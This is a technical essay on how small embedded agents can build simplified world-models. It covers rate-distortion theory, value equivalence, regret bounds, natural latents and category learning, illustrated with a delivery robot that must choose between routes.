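Training such a model is harder than defining it. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) studies a family of training methods that includes MuZero's, and proves that the sample-based versions can favour the wrong model when the model involves chance. For example, suppose the robot's model predicts each delivery by a random draw, which is 1 (the robot arrives) with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and training penalises the squared difference between the draw and the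 real result. With the true probability, $q = 0.59$, the two differ 48% of the time. With $q = 1$ they differ only 41% of the time, so training would favour a model in which the robot always arrives.

### The fewest bits for a given error

A small agent may be unable to achieve exact value equivalence, and often doesn't need it, because a planner only has to rank its actions correctly. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) points out that a model distorted by lack of memory can make the best action look no better than the others, or even worse. But if the model's estimate of each action's value is off by at most some amount, the best action still ranks first whenever its true value exceeds that of every other action by more than twice that amount.

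Rate-distortion theory is the study of how much information a description can leave out if some error is acceptable. Let $X$ be the thing described, $Z$ the description, and $d(X, Z)$ the distortion, a number that measures how bad it is to use $Z$ in place of $X$. The mutual information $I(X; Z)$ is the number of bits by which the description reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. The rate-distortion function is then

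$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{Z \,:\, \mathbb{E}[d(X, Z)] \le D} I(X; Z),$$

the fewest bits that a description must keep about $X$ if its average distortion is to be no more than $D$.

For the robot, $X$ is the condition of all 100 doors. The table gives $\mathcal{R}(0)$, the information needed to avoid errors completely, under four definitions of error.

| What counts as an error | Fewest bits per day |
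|---|---|
| Any mistake about the 100 doors | 46.9 |
| Any mistake about the ten doors on the two routes | 4.69 |
| Any mistake about whether each route is passable | 1.95 |
| A failed delivery when the other route was passable | 0.48 |

The last figure is low because on 52% of days the two routes are in the same condition and the choice makes no difference. The robot needs one bit on the other 48%. The figures are averages over many days, so on any single day a real robot would need a whole bit.

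The choice of distortion matters more here than the amount of memory. If the robot used its four bits to make as few mistakes as possible about the 100 doors, it would still get at least 8.8 wrong on an average day, compared with 10 if it had no memory and assumed that every door was passable.

### Choosing a model to learn

So far the robot has known how often doors are blocked. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies rate-distortion theory to an agent that has to learn such things from experience. Learning a complex environment exactly may take more information than the agent can gather or hold, so the agent chooses a simpler model to learn instead.

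The agent acts in a series of episodes, which for the robot might be single deliveries. It starts with a prior over possible environments, each of them a Markov decision process. In each episode it goes through five steps:

1. *Compress.* Find the most economical way to simplify the environments that the agent now thinks possible. The result is a rule that gives, for each environment, the probabilities of various simplified models. It keeps as few bits as possible about the environment while holding the average distortion to a chosen limit $D$.
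2. *Sample.* Pick an environment at random according to current beliefs, and use the rule to pick a simplified version of it.
3. *Plan.* Work out the best policy for the simplified version.
4. *Act.* Follow that policy for one episode.
5. *Update.* Use Bayes' rule to revise beliefs about the real environment.

Without the compression, the method is ordinary Thompson sampling. The distortion between two models is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over all states and all the chosen policies and functions. If $D$ is 0, the simplified model must be exactly value equivalent to the real environment.

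Suppose the robot moves to a new building where it doesn't know how often each door is blocked. With ordinary Thompson sampling, it would keep trying to learn 100 frequencies. With a suitable distortion limit, it would try to learn only how often each route is passable. The robot compresses again in every episode because its beliefs have changed. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the amount it still has to learn never rises on average.

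### What the simplification costs

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Suppose there are $K$ episodes of $L$ steps, and each step pays between 0 and 1. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the agent's expected total regret, averaged over its prior, is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K\, \mathcal{R}_1(D)} \; + \; 2KL\sqrt{D}.$$

The first term bounds the agent's expected regret from learning the simplified model, measured within that model. $\mathcal{R}_1(D)$ is the amount of information the agent needs, at the start of the first episode, to learn it. In every episode, the square of the expected regret is at most $\bar{\Gamma}$ times the information gained, so an episode that yields an amount $I$ of information adds at most $\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} I}$ to the regret. The agent can't gain more than $\mathcal{R}_1(D)$ in total, and the sum of these bounds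 is largest when it gains the same amount in each episode, which gives the first term. This term grows only with the square root of $K$, so its average per episode falls towards zero.

The second term comes from using a simplified model, and it doesn't fall. Since $D$ limits a squared error, $\sqrt{D}$ limits the error per step, which can add up to $L\sqrt{D}$ over an episode. The factor of two is there because the model can make the best policy look worse than it is and the policy the agent chooses look better than it is.

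The other form of the bound suits a designer who knows how much the agent can hold but not what error to accept. If the agent can acquire and retain $B$ bits, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K B} \; + \; 2KL\sqrt{\mathcal{D}_1(B)}.$$

$\mathcal{D}_1(B)$ is the lowest average distortion that $B$ bits allow, given the agent's initial beliefs. It is the inverse of the earlier trade-off, which gave the fewest bits needed for a given distortion. A larger $B$ raises the first term, because there is more to learn, and lowers the second, because the resulting model is better. The simplified model never takes more information to learn than the true environment would, according to *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022).

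The best level of detail therefore depends on how long the agent will use its model. A coarse model is better in a short life, when loss during learning dominates, but the permanent loss dominates in a long life and makes more detail worthwhile. The bound guarantees a small permanent loss only if $\sqrt{D}$ is very small. For episodes of ten steps, $\sqrt{D}$ must be at most 0.005 to guarantee a permanent loss of at most 0.1 per episode, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

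Both forms assume that a single $\bar{\Gamma}$ covers every episode, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave for later work to prove. Both forms also require the set of policies to include every deterministic policy, so the designer can't shrink it at will. Arumugam and Van Roy connect this requirement to a result in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the follow-up by Grimm and colleagues. If a model gives every deterministic policy its true value, the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment, and no looser requirement of this kind guarantees that.

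Learning is easier with a different distortion that compares only the values actions have when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. When the environment has finitely many states and no error is tolerated, the bound with this distortion grows roughly with the square root of the number of states, rather than in proportion to that number as it does with the original distortion.

### A thousand components

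To illustrate the benefit of simplifying, Arumugam and Van Roy imagine an environment made of $N$ smaller ones. Every action affects all of them, their rewards add up, and the $n$th never gives a reward above $1/n$. An agent using ordinary Thompson sampling would keep trying to learn all $N$. They suggest that learning a much smaller number would be enough, because the others add negligible reward.

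With 1,000 components, the most the agent could earn per step is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or 7.49. The first 100 components account for 5.19 of this, about 69%. The largest component left out, number 101, pays at most 0.0099, which is indeed negligible. But the 900 ignored components could together pay 2.30, nearly a third of the total. This remainder also grows without limit as the number of components increases:

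| Components | Attainable reward | Share in the first 100 | Reward in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 69% | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 53% | 4.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 36% | 9.21 |

An agent would have to learn 368 of 1,000 components, or about 368,000 of a million, to leave out no more than 1 unit of reward. The actual loss may be smaller, because ignored components can still yield some reward by chance.

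The example therefore supports simplification less well than it seems to. The algorithm avoids this problem because its distortion measures the error in the total. With a fixed $D$, it would keep more components as $N$ grew. An agent with a fixed number of bits can't do this, so its possible loss grows with $N$. If component $n$ could add at most $1/n^2$ to the reward, the first 100 would account for more than 99% of the possible total, however many components there were. How much a small agent can safely ignore depends on how quickly the importance of details falls off, as well as on whether each detail is small.

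Stopping abruptly after component 100 may also be a poor use of memory. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which treats an economic decision-maker as a channel of limited capacity, uses a standard result called reverse water-filling. To describe many independent, normally distributed quantities with the least total squared error, an agent should spend the most bits on those that vary most and none on those that vary less than some cut-off. For example, if quantity $n$ has a standard deviation of $1/n$ and the agent has 140 bits, the first quantity gets 6.6 bits, the 50th gets one, and those from the 100th onwards get none.

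### Who does the compressing?

The compression step is the weakest part of this theory for an embedded agent. To find the best simplification, the agent has to consider every environment it thinks possible, and repeat this in each episode. Value-guided construal has the same difficulty. The limit of $B$ bits applies only to what the agent learns about its target. The agent's beliefs still range over complete environments, and the simplified model still has as many states as the original. Arumugam and Van Roy sketch a version with fewer states, but its regret bound is only a conjecture.

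The best compression is usually found with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly improves a rough answer. In a companion paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy call the algorithm feasible when the possible outputs are discrete. How to handle large and continuous problems remains an open question.

The algorithm can fail even on a small problem. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran it for an agent with three actions, whose average rewards the agent believed to be about −1, 0 and 1, give or take 1. When the penalty for using information was small, the agent explored as in Thompson sampling. As the penalty grew, the agent gave up the worst action, then the middle one, and always took the best. When the penalty was extremely large,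 it chose all three actions equally often. This last result can't be optimal by the paper's own criterion, because always taking the best-looking action also uses no information and earns more reward. The algorithm probably stopped too early, since each round changes the answer very little when the penalty is large.

The guarantee also requires realizability, because it averages regret over environments drawn from the agent's prior. Arumugam and Van Roy explain how an agent with a complete set of hypotheses should choose a simple target, but a small agent doesn't have one.

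Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, addresses the narrower question of when to add detail. The error in an agent's estimates of value has two sources: the agent hasn't finished learning its coarse model, and the model is coarse. Rosas proves that

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big).$$

Adding detail to the model helps little while the learning error is larger than the abstraction error. The agent should refine its model once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. In three small tasks, agents that followed this rule found optimal policies while keeping the equivalent of 32%, 16% and 13% of the possible state-action pairs. An exact method, which merges only pairs that are perfectly interchangeable, kept 95%, 33% and 20%.

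In a fourth task, the agent kept a ring of computers running, and each computer was more likely to fail if its neighbours were down. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the detail to achieve 99% of the best result. This is more encouraging than the result for the thousand components, but the rings were small, and every task was simple enough for a program to list all its states.

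### Dividing a small memory

Two detailed states can share a memory slot if the same action is good enough in both. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents with a fixed number of slots. A group of histories can share a slot without losing more than a set amount of reward exactly when a single action comes within that amount of the best for each history.

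A group of histories can't always share a slot, even if every pair in it can. Suppose there are three routes, and a different one is blocked on each of three days. Any two of the days can share a slot, because one route is clear on both, but all three can't, because no route is clear every day. Finding the best way to divide histories among slots is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case.

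The same paper presents DeMem, a program that splits a slot when the evidence shows that two of its histories need different actions. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 91.1% with one language model and 92.0% with another, while the best rival scored 88.8% and 90.6%. These leads are smaller than the typical variation between runs, which is about four percentage points. A more useful finding is that similarity between descriptions hardly predicted which evidence belonged together, with a rank correlation of 0.10. DeMem's limit applies only to the slots it uses when answering, not to everything it stores.

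An agent must also divide its memory between its model and its plans. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave an agent 500 units of memory, each of which could hold either one remembered step for the model or one node of the search for a plan. The agent navigated a corridor where more distant goals gave larger rewards, and it did best when it split its memory about equally between the two uses. With too little memory for planning, it couldn't search far enough to reach a goal, and its model lacked the steps that led there if it had too little memory for those. A coarser model can therefore improve an agent's plans by leaving more memory for planning.

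A second experiment divided a small neural network between lasting knowledge and knowledge of the current task. The agent earned about 0.2 per step with an equal split and about 0.3 when only 10% went to lasting knowledge. In a much larger network, it earned about 0.3 with every split, so the division mattered only when the network was small.

An agent with general knowledge can also store less about each experience, because it can leave out whatever its world-model would predict. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this in *MemoWM* to cut storage per experience by 54% compared with the rival that stored least, while giving slightly better answers than the most accurate rival. The world-model also takes up memory. When they included it, the model size that minimised total storage was larger for agents that kept more experiences, so a large world-model is worth the memory only if the agent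 will use it often.

### When the options change

A model with just enough detail for one task may be too coarse for another, as the repair question showed. A coarse model can also fail when the goal stays the same. Suppose the building gets a new corridor that lets the robot switch between its two routes after the third door, which gives it two more possible paths. Its goal is still only to deliver. If it knew every door, it could deliver on 89% of days.

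With the two-bit model, the robot delivers 86% of the time. When both routes are blocked, it has to guess which of the two mixed routes to try. The robot has four bits, which would be enough for the full 89% if it used one for each half of each route. But it can't work out the condition of the halves from its two old facts, so it would have to go back to the doors.

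## Do useful concepts depend on the goal or on the world?

The delivery robot's two-bit model records whether each of its two routes is passable. Someone who never used those routes would have no reason to group the doors that way. Value equivalence depends on the goal in the same way. Yet people with very different aims all have concepts such as "tree" and "temperature". If the world makes some concepts useful for almost any goal, a small agent could learn those and keep them when its goals change.

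### Gases and street maps

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth claims that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. Abstraction means discarding information about a system while keeping enough to answer some class of questions about it.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. To predict the pressure $p$, a physicist can ignore all of these and keep only the volume $V$, the number of molecules $N$ and their average energy of motion $\bar{E}$:

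$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \bar{E}.$$

A street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and the width of the streets. But anyone who wants to know how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum can measure the distance between their symbols on the map and apply the scale.

Wentworth lists what a theory of abstraction would have to explain:

- which questions a map can answer reliably, given the process that produced it;
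- how to translate a question about the world into a question about the map, and back;
- which kinds of question about a given world a much smaller map could answer;
- how to make a map that leaves out as much as possible but still answers a chosen class of questions;
- which worlds a given map might represent;
- how to use several maps together, as a construction crew does when it needs both a street map and a map of the water mains to decide where to dig.

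A planner's world-model must also be causal, so that the planner can predict what would happen if it acted differently. The planner has to recognise its own actions in the model.

Wentworth offers the claim as an intuition. It is most convincing for world-models and less so for decision theory, where Wentworth leaves open how an agent should treat copies of itself. Rate-distortion theory already partly explains how to make the smallest map for a chosen class of questions, but somebody still has to choose the class. The third item on the list is different because it concerns what the world itself makes easy to summarise.

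### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that little information about a system's details remains relevant far from the system, and that a wide variety of agents will therefore arrive at similar concepts, whatever their goals.

Noise is one reason details might stop mattering. Suppose a fact worth one bit passes along a chain of places, and noise reverses it with probability 0.1 at each step. The first place has 0.53 bits of information about the original fact, and the tenth has only 0.008. If instead 101 copies of the fact travel side by side, and each place resets all of them to the majority value, the fact survives for any practical number of steps.

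Whatever its goal, an agent far from a system can learn only the facts about it that can be found in many places at once. More fragile facts are lost before they reach the agent. In a gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the details of each molecule's motion, but a thermometer gives the same reading almost anywhere in the container.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define which latents count as natural. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe, and $\Lambda$ a latent. The first condition, mediation, is that the parts are independent given the latent:

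$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The second condition, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to recover the latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $X_1$. Few real latents meet both conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow small errors in each.

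Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 500 times, and then another 500 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, because anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. Each batch also fixes the bias fairly well on its own. The standard error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022.$$

No finite number of flips could determine the bias exactly. But suppose the coin is one of 11, with biases of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A single batch of flips is then enough to identify the right coin at least 97% of the time, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent.

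The bias is also a very short summary of a batch. A batch can contain up to 500 bits, but 3.5 bits are enough to identify which of the 11 coins it came from, and even the delivery robot could store that. The first batch is informative about the second only through the bias, so an agent can keep the bias and discard the flips, whatever it wants to know about the second batch.

Whether redundancy holds depends on how the flips are divided into batches. If each flip is a separate part, redundancy fails because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. A looser version of redundancy requires only that the latent be recoverable from fewer than all of the parts. The bias meets this version because any 999 of the 1,000 flips give almost the same estimate as all of them. Wentworth and Lorell make this point about a die, and note that two batches of 500 rolls probably give much better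 error bounds than 1,000 single rolls.

They calculate the error for a simpler latent, which is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If each batch has 1,000 flips and every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this latent. With batches of 500, the figure is about 0.08 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

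### Translating between two agents

The main theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may contain quite different latents. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts;
- they give the same probability to every combination of observations of those parts;
- in each agent's model, the parts are independent given that agent's latent.

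Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers. According to the theorem, she has this guarantee for every latent Bob might use if and only if her latent is natural.

In the exact case, the proof is short. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so she can calculate it from either part and always get the same answer. Given the value of Bob's latent, the parts are independent, so her two answers are also independent. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

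For the other direction, Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because the two parts are independent given either one. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone and also a function of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob might have no concept of bias and think instead about the coin's shape, its weight and how the thrower's hand moves. If his model meets the theorem's assumptions, his latents still determine the bias. The theorem doesn't depend on either agent's goals, so it is the best formal support for the idea that some concepts depend on the world rather than on the goal.

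However, critics have objected that the theorem concerns information and not computation. Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's model, as the theorem guarantees, even if computing it from his model were infeasible. The theorem also doesn't prove that agents will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that agents will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts, which should suit any system with limited capacity.

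The argument also depends on the assumption that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way. Suppose Bob describes the 1,000 flips by the total number of heads and the difference between the two batches. These two numbers determine how many heads each batch contained. The total determines the bias about as well as anything can, but the difference gives almost no information about it, so the bias is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, which favours the batches. This is a reasonable choice, but an agent's goals can affect how it divides the world, as in the example of the robot's doors.

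### Things to save from a fire

The doors of the robot's building are independent of each other. By the argument in the proof, anything that could be recovered from each of two independent doors would have to be constant, so no latent with more than one possible value is natural over the doors. By this standard there are no concepts in the building for the robot to use, even though its most useful concept is "the first route is passable".

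In psychology, Barsalou's *Ad hoc categories* (1983) distinguishes two kinds of category. Common categories follow correlations in the world. For example, an animal with feathers is likely to fly and build nests, and unlikely to have gills. People create ad hoc categories to achieve a goal, and these categories cut across such correlations. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket have little in common, but they can all be things to save from a house fire. Ice, paper plates and balloons are similarly unrelated, except as things to buy for a party.

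Barsalou found that people treat such groups much like ordinary categories. They judge some members to be better examples than others, just as they judge a chair to be a better example of furniture than a bookcase. These differences were as large in ad hoc categories as in common ones, even though ad hoc categories were much less well established in memory.

Goals also affect categories that seem to come from the world. Later experiments found that how good an example something is of a common category depends partly on how well it serves the goals people associate with that category. More nutritious vegetables, for instance, are better examples of vegetables. Similarity to other members also mattered for common categories, but not for categories made to serve a goal.

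Useful concepts also depend on the world. The person in the burning house already recognises a dog and a blanket as distinct objects, and the goal only selects among them. The robot's building could contain a natural concept too. Suppose the caretaker closes the east wing on some days, and each of its 20 doors is then blocked with probability 0.95 instead of 0.1. Checking any ten of those doors shows, almost without error, whether the wing is closed, and the doors are independent given whether the wing is closed. "The east wing is closed" is then nearly a natural latent, and it would be as useful to a cleaner or a burglar as to the delivery robot.

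Even "the first route is passable" becomes natural if the parts are the robot's trips instead of the doors. If the doors stay as they are all day, morning and afternoon trips along the first route have the same result, and either one reveals whether the route is passable. Only an agent that uses the route would make those trips. So useful concepts seem to depend on both the goal and the world. The goal can help determine which parts of the world an agent compares, and what those parts have in common then depends on the world.

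### Two players with one board

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view to Wentworth's, arguing that agents share concepts almost entirely because the agents themselves are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a spider's brain couldn't hold the concept "Bulgaria", however much information about the country it received.

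In the essay's best example, two agents differ only in their goals. Each plays a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, and can change the colour of any square. The first agent scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. The second scores for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white ones around the rim. Each agent has to use a short program, so it can't list what to do for each of the 36 squares. The first would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "rim".

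The example is convincing, but the game has little of the structure the hypothesis relies on. If the squares start with independent random colours, the board has no natural latents, for the same reason that the doors have none, so the concepts can only come from the goals.

One reader replied that the result changes if both agents play on the same board, because each then has to predict what the other will do. The first agent needs the concept "rim" even though the rim is irrelevant to its own score. An agent's goals are also part of the world for a visitor who finds a finished board and doesn't know which agent played on it. The visitor can identify the player from either the left or the right half of the board, so the player's identity is a natural latent.

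In the same discussion, a defender of the hypothesis accepted that agents must share an environment, but denied that they need similar goals or senses. They argued that agents with fairly general abilities should converge because natural concepts are the efficient way to reason accurately. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, yet they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Weaker agents will typically use only some of the natural concepts, and similar goals make it more likely that they use the same ones.

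Even under this reply, which concepts are useful to an agent as small as the delivery robot depends largely on its goal. An agent with room for four bits has to leave out most of the concepts available in its world, and its goal is the obvious basis for choosing which to keep.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

The most direct recent evidence comes from neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision network finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the average share of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures. Random choices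 would score about 0.01.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, so fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data agreed just as much as the collection grew. The score for text and images also held steady if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, though using more neighbours makes the test coarser.

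Koepke and colleagues' explanation is that in a small collection, two networks may match an item to the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision network might match a photo of a car to another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches the caption to one about the same model of car. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

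*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement when the captions describe the pictures well. The score then rose above 0.3, which was higher than the score for CLIP, a model explicitly trained to match images to text. Two networks trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether more capable language models agree better with vision models, a trend that Koepke and colleagues had found to level off in recent models. With detailed captions, however, the correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 across 21 language models. It fell to 0.59 when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length, and was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions of the original test. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of mathematical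 reasoning.

These results again support the trend, but they don't resolve the objection about scale, because Herbst and colleagues drew only 1,024 pairs at a time. The two studies support convergence on coarse categories and count against convergence on a complete shared representation. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires convergence only on coarse categories, so the two studies don't refute it.

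The support is weaker than it looks because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they chose subjects that mattered to them. Two networks could agree on "car" because cars are a natural category, or because both learned from data made by people, who use cars.

The evidence about people is similarly ambiguous. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. So babies must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear it, and other people must have settled on much the same candidates. But babies also share bodies, senses and needs with the adults who teach them.

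*Abstractions are not Natural* would predict the same result. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* proposes that some human concepts vary with local purposes. On this hypothesis, instances of anger don't share a fixed physical form. Instances in a negotiation might share the aim of winning, and instances in a joint effort might share the aim of being part of a group.

### What would count as evidence

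A better test would vary the agents' goals and use no human data. Researchers could put agents in a building with a wing that sometimes closes, train some to make deliveries, some to clean and some to look for fires, and then examine what the agents represent. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will all represent whether the wing is closed, and that their concepts will overlap more as their abilities become more general. Finding the same in agents with different sensors would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

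If capable agents developed different concepts solely because their goals differed, and the differences persisted as the agents became more capable, that would support the view that concepts depend on goals. The defender of the opposing hypothesis, that concepts depend on the world, agrees that this would be one of the clearest ways to falsify that hypothesis. The defender also expects natural concepts to form a discrete set, so it would count against the hypothesis if agents' concepts shifted smoothly with every small change in their goals.

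The phrase "general abilities" is the weak point. If every agent that fails to converge is judged not capable enough, the hypothesis can't fail, so researchers would have to fix a measure of ability in advance. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the same complaint about the words "wide variety" and "similar". It also reports a suggestion for making them precise, namely that small changes to a goal should barely alter an agent's concepts and only an enormously different goal should alter them greatly. Nobody has yet turned this into a theorem or an experiment that would settle the question.

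### When a concept changes what it describes

All of this assumes that the world stays the same whatever concepts an agent uses. Wentworth accepts that an embedded agent can't always rely on this. A report that one of two roads is clear, like the map of the road under construction, can prove wrong because drivers act on it. A traffic service therefore does better to split drivers between the two roads at random. Wentworth plans to first develop a theory of abstraction for cases without such feedback, and expects it to show how to handle the harder cases.

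Demski replied in the discussion below *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Reflective oracles use probabilities to handle self-reference, but Demski doubts that these are probabilities in the usual sense. A driver who is unsure whether there has been an accident could find out, but the traffic service can't find out which road will be clear, because publishing any firm prediction would make it false. Ordinary uncertainty and this forced randomness may be fundamentally different, and Demski suggests that the same may be true of abstraction.

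The problem could arise with natural latents, because their definition assumes a fixed probability for every combination of observations. If drivers act on the label "clear", those probabilities depend on which labels the service uses, so there is no fixed set of probabilities for working out which labels are natural.

Wentworth thought Demski's worry pointed to the right problem, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. Demski thought Wentworth's approach could work, but expected that anticipating self-reference would give researchers much more guidance. Logical induction is a partial precedent for Wentworth's approach, because its criterion doesn't mention self-reference, yet it can handle sentences about its own prices. But those prices don't have to obey the laws of probability on any given day, which is the sort of change in the nature of belief that Demski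 had in mind.

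## How does an agent match a situation to a category, and what do mistakes cost?

Category matching means deciding which of an agent's stored categories a thing or situation falls under. For example, the delivery robot can use its two-bit model to choose which way to go once it knows whether each route is passable, but it has no sensor that directly detects passability. When it gets a sensor reading at a door, it has to decide whether the door counts as passable before it can use the model.

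### From features to category and back

*A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (Jakovac and Telcs, 2026) defines a category as a set of states of the world that differ only in irrelevant details. The category of states that contain a certain book, for instance, includes states with Mars in every possible position. Such sets are usually enormous. Each of the building's 100 doors can be passable or blocked, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The category "the first route is passable" contains 2⁹⁵ of them, or about 4 × 10²⁸, because the 95 doors off the route can be in either condition. No agent could match a situation to this category by searching a list of its members.

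An agent matches a situation to a category by its features. A feature, like a category, picks out a set of states, such as all those in which a robot's sensor reads "half-open". The reading identifies the category only if all those states belong to the same one. Usually they don't, so the agent has to work out how probable each category is.

Once an agent has matched a situation to a category, it can use the category to infer things it hasn't observed. Someone who recognises a chair by its outline expects it to hold their weight. Matching helps with planning only because a category implies more than the features used to recognise it.

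### Where the features come from

Psychological models of category learning usually start with a short list of features that the modeller has chosen. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, argue that a robot or an animal must derive anything like that list from its sensor data. It must first focus its attention, because its sensors deliver a constantly changing stream of data. It must then reduce the number of dimensions in which the data vary, because one object produces very different readings from different angles and distances. Their robot had eight infrared sensors with about 1,000 possible readings each, giving 10²⁴ combinations.

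In a 1996 study by Stefano Nolfi, a robot five centimetres across had to tell walls from small cylinders. Nolfi recorded its sensor readings from 180 orientations and 20 distances, and trained neural networks to classify them. The simplest networks got 22% right, and larger ones got about 35%. Guessing between two answers would get 50% right, so Nolfi presumably counted only clear answers as correct. Some failures were unavoidable, because the robot had no sensors at the back and couldn't detect anything beyond about five centimetres. But the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object.

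Nolfi then let simulated robots move, and bred their control networks over 100 generations by copying the best ones with random changes. The evolved robots found the cylinders and stayed near them. They kept moving slightly back and forth and from side to side, which held them within a narrow range of angles and distances.

Pfeifer and Scheier designed a robot to exploit this effect. It had to learn to collect small cylinders and leave large ones, which were too heavy for it to lift. From random positions, its sensor readings varied in four dimensions. When it circled an object, they varied in only one, which corresponded to how fast the robot was turning. It turned faster around small cylinders, so a single cut-off could separate the two kinds. The steady readings also indicated that something was worth attending to, so circling helped this robot both attend to an object and categorise it.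 Attention needn't be a separate step before categorisation, even though it comes first in the argument.

Matching is easier for the delivery robot. Its map shows which door is next, and the robot always approaches along a corridor, so little varies except how far the door is open.

### Anderson's rational model

An agent with a list of features still has to decide how many categories to have and where to put each new object. The psychologist John Anderson's rational model of categorisation (1991) treats both decisions as Bayesian inference. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) sets out the model and its mathematics.

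Suppose an agent has seen $n$ objects and put $M_k$ of them into group $k$. Before it looks at the next object, it gives each existing group, and the possibility of a new one, these probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{cM_k}{(1-c) + cn}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \frac{1-c}{(1-c) + cn}.$$

Here $c$ is the coupling probability, the chance that any two objects belong together. Large groups attract new members, but a new group always remains possible. Once the agent has observed the object's features $F$, it updates by Bayes' rule and predicts an unobserved feature $j$ by averaging over the groups:

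$$P(k \mid F) \propto P(k)\,P(F \mid k), \qquad P(j \mid F) = \sum_k P(k \mid F)\,P(j \mid k).$$

A category's name counts as one more feature, so the agent predicts "passable" in the same way as "heavy".

Suppose a robot with more memory has seen ten doors. Eight were wooden and stayed passable in the evening, and two were metal and didn't. The next door is metal. With $c = 0.3$ and the simplest assumptions about how common each feature is, the model gives these results:

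| Group | Probability before looking | Chance that a member is metal | Probability after looking | Chance that a member is blocked in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight wooden doors | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| The two metal doors | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| A new group | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The chance that the new door is blocked in the evening, averaged over the groups, is 0.52. A robot that put the door into its most probable group would estimate 0.75, which is too confident given only two metal doors.

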